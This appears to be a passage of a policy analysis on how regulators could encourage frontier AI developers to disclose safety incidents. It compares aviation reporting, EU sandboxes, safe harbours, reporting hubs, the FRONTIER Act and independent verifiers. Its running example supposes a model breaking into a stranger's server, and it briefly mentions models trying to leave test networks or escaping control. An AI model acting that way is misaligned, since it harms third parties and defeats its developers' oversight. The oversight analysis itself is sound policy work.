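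The companies' internal messages from the weeks between discovery and disclosure would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether lawyers delayed the Medicare email. The FTC can demand those messages, and so can congressional Democrats once they take control of both houses in January. Their planned investigations include how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

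## Ways to let a developer disclose once and rely on the answer

Besides asking for the companies' messages, the new Congress could change what a developer risks by reporting. In the running example, a developer whose model broke into a stranger's server faces both a regulator and a state attorney general. Reporting to the regulator costs the developer $55 million on average, because the attorney general may hear of the report, while staying silent costs $36 million. Some reforms would lower the cost of reporting, some would raise the cost of silence, and others would make one authority's answer count with the rest.

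### A recipient that cannot punish

American pilots can report their own mistakes through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA, an agency with no power over their licences. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

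The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received well over a million.

NASA's analysts read the reports, call the pilot if they need more detail, and remove names before they share the lesson. The FAA's own rules bar it from using the reports in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported to NASA within 10 days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still on them.

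The waiver matters as much as the secrecy. Suppose the developer could report to a similar body that had no power to delay its launch, at a cost of $1 million in staff time. If the body only kept the report secret, the regulator and the attorney general might still discover the break-in themselves, so reporting would cost $37 million, slightly more than staying silent. If the regulator also waived its penalty for companies that had reported, the cost would fall to $7 million.

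AI developers are harder to keep anonymous than pilots because there are so few of them. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest removing developers' names from some of the reports that go to rival developers and outside experts, but giving the names to trusted government bodies. They accept that readers may still recognise a company from the tests it ran.

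The aviation exclusions would also leave out much of what worries an AI developer. If a model broke into a third party's server, the incident would be closer to an accident than to a near miss, and prosecutors might call it a crime. The aviation rules would better suit an incident in which a model tried to leave its test network and failed.

Like NASA, CAISI has no power to punish, but it belongs to the same department as the export control office, whereas NASA is independent of the department that contains the FAA. Congress could bar CAISI from sharing reports for use in enforcement, or give the job to an agency further from the regulators. Either way, the officials with the power to act would know less. NASA can warn airlines about a confusing chart without naming the pilot who misread it, but an official who needs to stop a dangerous model has to know which developer it belongs to.

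### Protection from fines

Under the EU AI Act, the company instead talks to a regulator, and the law limits the fines. Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision and according to an agreed plan. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it for breaking the AI Act. It must still compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can halt the tests if they reveal a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

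Article 57 also protects the company from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on it. An authority that did not take part can still fine the company, so the company has a reason to invite every regulator that might do so.

In the running example, if only the regulator offered protection, reporting would still cost $45 million, more than staying silent. If the attorney general also took part and waived the penalty, the only remaining cost would be $15 million from the delay.

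Article 57 currently offers frontier developers little. National authorities run most of the sandboxes, but the Commission enforces the duties on frontier models, and the article does not clearly bind the Commission. A developer whose model broke into a server outside a sandbox would get no protection. Supervision also takes officials' time, which limits how many companies an authority can admit.

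Kolt and colleagues propose broader protection for frontier AI developers through a safe harbour from legal liability arising from their part in a reporting system. They would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggest that approved auditors could help detect it. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from such protection, although others came from universities and research institutes.

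One model is environmental law. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a penalty for a company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The waiver doesn't cover repeat violations or those that cause serious harm.

### Do safe harbours excuse negligence?

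If a developer can avoid the penalty for a model's escape by reporting it, the developer might spend less on containment and rely on reporting instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, rejects such protection. Under the federal legislation proposed in its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, passing a safety examination would never give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability.

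The worry is justified for a complete waiver. When the developer could report to a body like NASA at a cost of $7 million, a break-in cost it $7 million instead of $36 million, so it had much less reason to prevent one.

A reduced penalty avoids most of this problem. Suppose the regulator and the attorney general agreed to charge a combined $20 million after a report. The delay would bring the total cost of reporting to $35 million, so the developer would report, and a break-in would cost it almost as much as before. Victims could still sue for their losses. Excluding reckless conduct from the reduction would also preserve the incentive to take care, but only a clear definition of recklessness would reassure a developer deciding whether to come forward.

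ARI does promise that "no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone". This protects the statement but not the conduct it describes. A developer that reported a break-in could still face the full penalty for it, with its own report as evidence, so the promise would not change the figures in the example. The promise makes more sense for the disclosures it was mainly meant to cover, quarterly reports on how far AI has automated a company's own research, because what they reveal may worry officials but will often break no rule.

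### One hub and a lead agency

Cybersecurity offers a model for a single reporting hub. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can tell a coordinator, which passes the details to the people who can fix it before the public hears about it. An AI hub would receive a developer's findings, judge how serious they were and send them to the agency responsible for that danger. For example, it might send a report about attacks on power grids to CISA and one about nuclear weapons to the Energy Department. If Australia had had such a hub, OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal might not have sat unread in a public inbox for 36 hours.

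A hub needs staff who can understand test results, and very good security, because foreign intelligence services would want its files. A hub would also make spillover worse unless the law limited what recipients could do with a report. If it saved the developer $2 million but raised the attorney general's chance of hearing about the break-in from 50% to 80%, the cost of reporting would rise from $55 million to $71 million.

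Congress wrote limits of this kind into the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, under which operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks to CISA. Federal, state and local governments may not use information obtained solely from such a report to regulate or punish the company, unless they accept the CISA report in place of one they require themselves. The company does not lose legal privilege by reporting, and plaintiffs cannot use the report as evidence.

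These rules would remove many of the risks that keep a developer silent, but Congress designed them for victims of attacks. They let officials use a report to prosecute crimes arising from the attack it describes. That reassures a power company attacked by hackers, but not a developer whose own model did the hacking. The word "solely" also leaves a gap, since an agency could hear about an incident, begin its own investigation and obtain the same facts by subpoena.

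Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could report a dangerous capability to only some agencies. This would reduce spillover without a new law, but the developer would have to know which agency could deal with the danger.

A lead agency would collect the developer's reports, consult the other agencies, and give the developer one answer that they all had to respect, as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States does. The other agencies might agree not to act for six months on facts the developer had disclosed, unless the developer had left out something important. They would give up power in return for information they might otherwise never get. The main risk is that one agency's mistake would bind all of them.

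### Reports under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create a federal hub but not a lead agency of this kind. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

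Under the bill, developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Its definition of these incidents is broader than the state laws' and includes stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, although the bill does not define loss of control either. The ordinary break-in from the running example, which none of the three state laws covers, might therefore qualify.

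The Under Secretary would have to restrict the reports to staff who needed to see them. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive them, and the bill doesn't limit how attorneys general may use what they read. Reporting would then cost the developer in the example $85 million, as it would in Illinois.

The bill instead relies on heavier penalties for failing to report, up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. After 164 days, the maximum penalty would exceed the roughly $163 million needed to get the developer in the example to report. The state fines are far below that amount.

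The bill would partly limit overlapping lawsuits. If the US Attorney General sued a developer for failing to report, state attorneys general could not bring new cases over the same violation, and courts would pause any state cases already under way. The pause would end if the federal case was dismissed without a binding decision. If the US Attorney General did not sue, several states could still sue at once.

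These rules apply only to violations of the bill's own duties. A state could still sue over the break-in itself under a general law, such as one on computer crime or consumer protection. Crowell & Moring describe two other bills before Congress, one by Senators Hawley and Murphy and one by Trahan, that would also let people sue developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.

### Overriding state laws

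The federal hub would do little to reduce a developer's paperwork if the developer still had to report to every state. Section 9 therefore bars states from placing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reporting, a restriction known as pre-emption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets.

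An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

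The July bill pre-empts state law on fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It explicitly lets states protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce laws that do not target AI developers.

One drawback is that section 9 covers every developer of an AI model, while the federal reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A state could not make a smaller developer report a near-catastrophe, and federal law would not require it to either. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap might grow as developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

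The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, made a similar case at a December panel, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He pointed to state online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do it. Such conflicts are a good reason for one standard. The three frontier AI acts conflict much less, since a developer can send much the same report to each state.

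Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states had acted because Congress had not. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to what section 9 does. But he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and section 9 would probably block much of it.

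ARI proposes a compromise in which complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. A developer could then send one report in most cases, but a strict state could still demand more and add a second duty at any time. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

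None of these changes is likely soon. Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that one would. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Emergency orders on written terms

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could limit particular users or uses instead of shutting the model down. The order would have to describe the danger, set out the conditions for lifting it and explain how, if at all, the developer could correct the problem.

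A provisional order would last at most 45 days. Commerce would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The developer could request a hearing, where Commerce would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger remained. Once the developer met the conditions, the Secretary would have to lift the order.

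A company deciding whether to report a flaw after launch could use these terms to estimate its risk, but the letter that restored Anthropic's models included no such terms.

No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop one who tried. This would give the developer some assurance that another office would not act after Commerce decided against an order. But the rule would cover only restrictions made on that ground. The June directive against Anthropic cited the risk of foreign military intelligence use, and a future Secretary could do the same under export control law. The flaw in Fable 5 also may not have amounted to a catastrophic risk.

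The bill also keeps most disputes over provisional orders out of court until there is a final order, so a developer could lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the facts. ARI would let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That would better protect developers from a mistaken order, but officials would have only three days to gather evidence about a complicated model.

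Congress could also undo the exclusivity. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents. If both bills passed and Lieu's expressly mentioned section 8, a developer would again face two agencies that could stop its model.

### Assessors from outside the deciding agency

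Authorities might rely on one another's answers more readily if they trusted the tests behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA director both setting and applying the threshold for covered models. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

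These centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. But the Defense Department would choose them and already has contracts with them. That makes them less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the same department.

The Federation bases its approach on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, other agencies must normally presume an existing security assessment is adequate instead of repeating it. A similar presumption for frontier models would let a developer use one set of test results with several agencies. Each agency could still decide the risk was too high, so the developer would save time but have no guarantee of approval. An extra assessor also adds a step to a 30-day review.

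The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the trusted partners who get models early. This would help smaller security firms that do not know how to qualify, but it would not change what developers have to disclose.

The FRONTIER Act would use private assessors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would see unredacted records and, at least every six months, report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

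A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to correct it. The verifier would therefore have a strong reason to record every problem it found. State attorneys general could opt in to receive its reports, and the verifier could refer violations to them directly, so a developer could hardly treat it as a confidential adviser.

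Verifiers would encourage disclosure mainly by making incidents harder to hide. Suppose a verifier's access to the logs raised each enforcer's chance of discovering the break-in to 60%. Silence would then cost the developer $96 million, and it would report even if the attorney general was certain to hear about it and offered no leniency. The developer might respond by keeping fewer records or running fewer optional tests, so the verifier would also have to check for missing records and tests.

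ARI thinks the market for verifiers is too immature to rely on, so it would begin with government examiners alone. In a second phase, the developer would choose an accredited verifier to examine it alongside the government. In the third, two private verifiers would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government, which would still do some of the work itself. This would avoid one weakness of bank supervision, where the stricter examiner conducted only every other examination of each bank.

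Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. The two plans differ most over liability. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct. ARI would allow limited protection at first, to help the market grow, but remove it once the public depended on the verifiers' work.

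The six signatories of the White House accord promised to have external auditors by 31 December 2026 and committees of independent directors by 31 January 2027, but a company that missed either date would not break any law.

The accord could still help with late discovery, because an auditor or director who asks for the test logs may find what nobody else has looked for. It does less to make a company confident about talking to the government, because the FTC could also demand the auditor's report. A company that expects this may ask its auditor to put less in writing.

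### How the designs compare

Most of the designs make it safer either to disclose or to rely on the government's answer, but not both. A developer would probably need a combination, such as a hub with limits on how reports can be used, a reduced penalty that every enforcer accepted, and written conditions for restricting a model.

| Design | Spillover | Stacked penalties | Non-binding answers | Revocation |
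|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate recipient, as in aviation | Yes, except for crimes and accidents | Partly; one agency waives its penalty | No | No |
| EU sandbox | Partly; authorities that take part cannot fine | Partly; victims can still sue | Partly; following guidance prevents fines | No; the authority can halt tests |
| Liability safe harbour | Partly; reports still travel but do less harm | Yes, if it binds every enforcer | No | No |
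| Reporting hub with limits on use | Mostly; prosecutors may be exempt | Partly | No | No |
| Lead agency | No | Partly, if others agree not to act | Yes, if others must respect the answer | Partly, for a fixed period |
| FRONTIER Act | No; state attorneys general can get reports | Partly; a federal suit pauses state suits over the same violation | No | Partly; orders need written conditions |
| ARI's plan | No | No | No | Partly; a court must approve any extension beyond 72 hours |
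| Federally funded research centres | No | No | Partly, if agencies accept one another's tests | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No |
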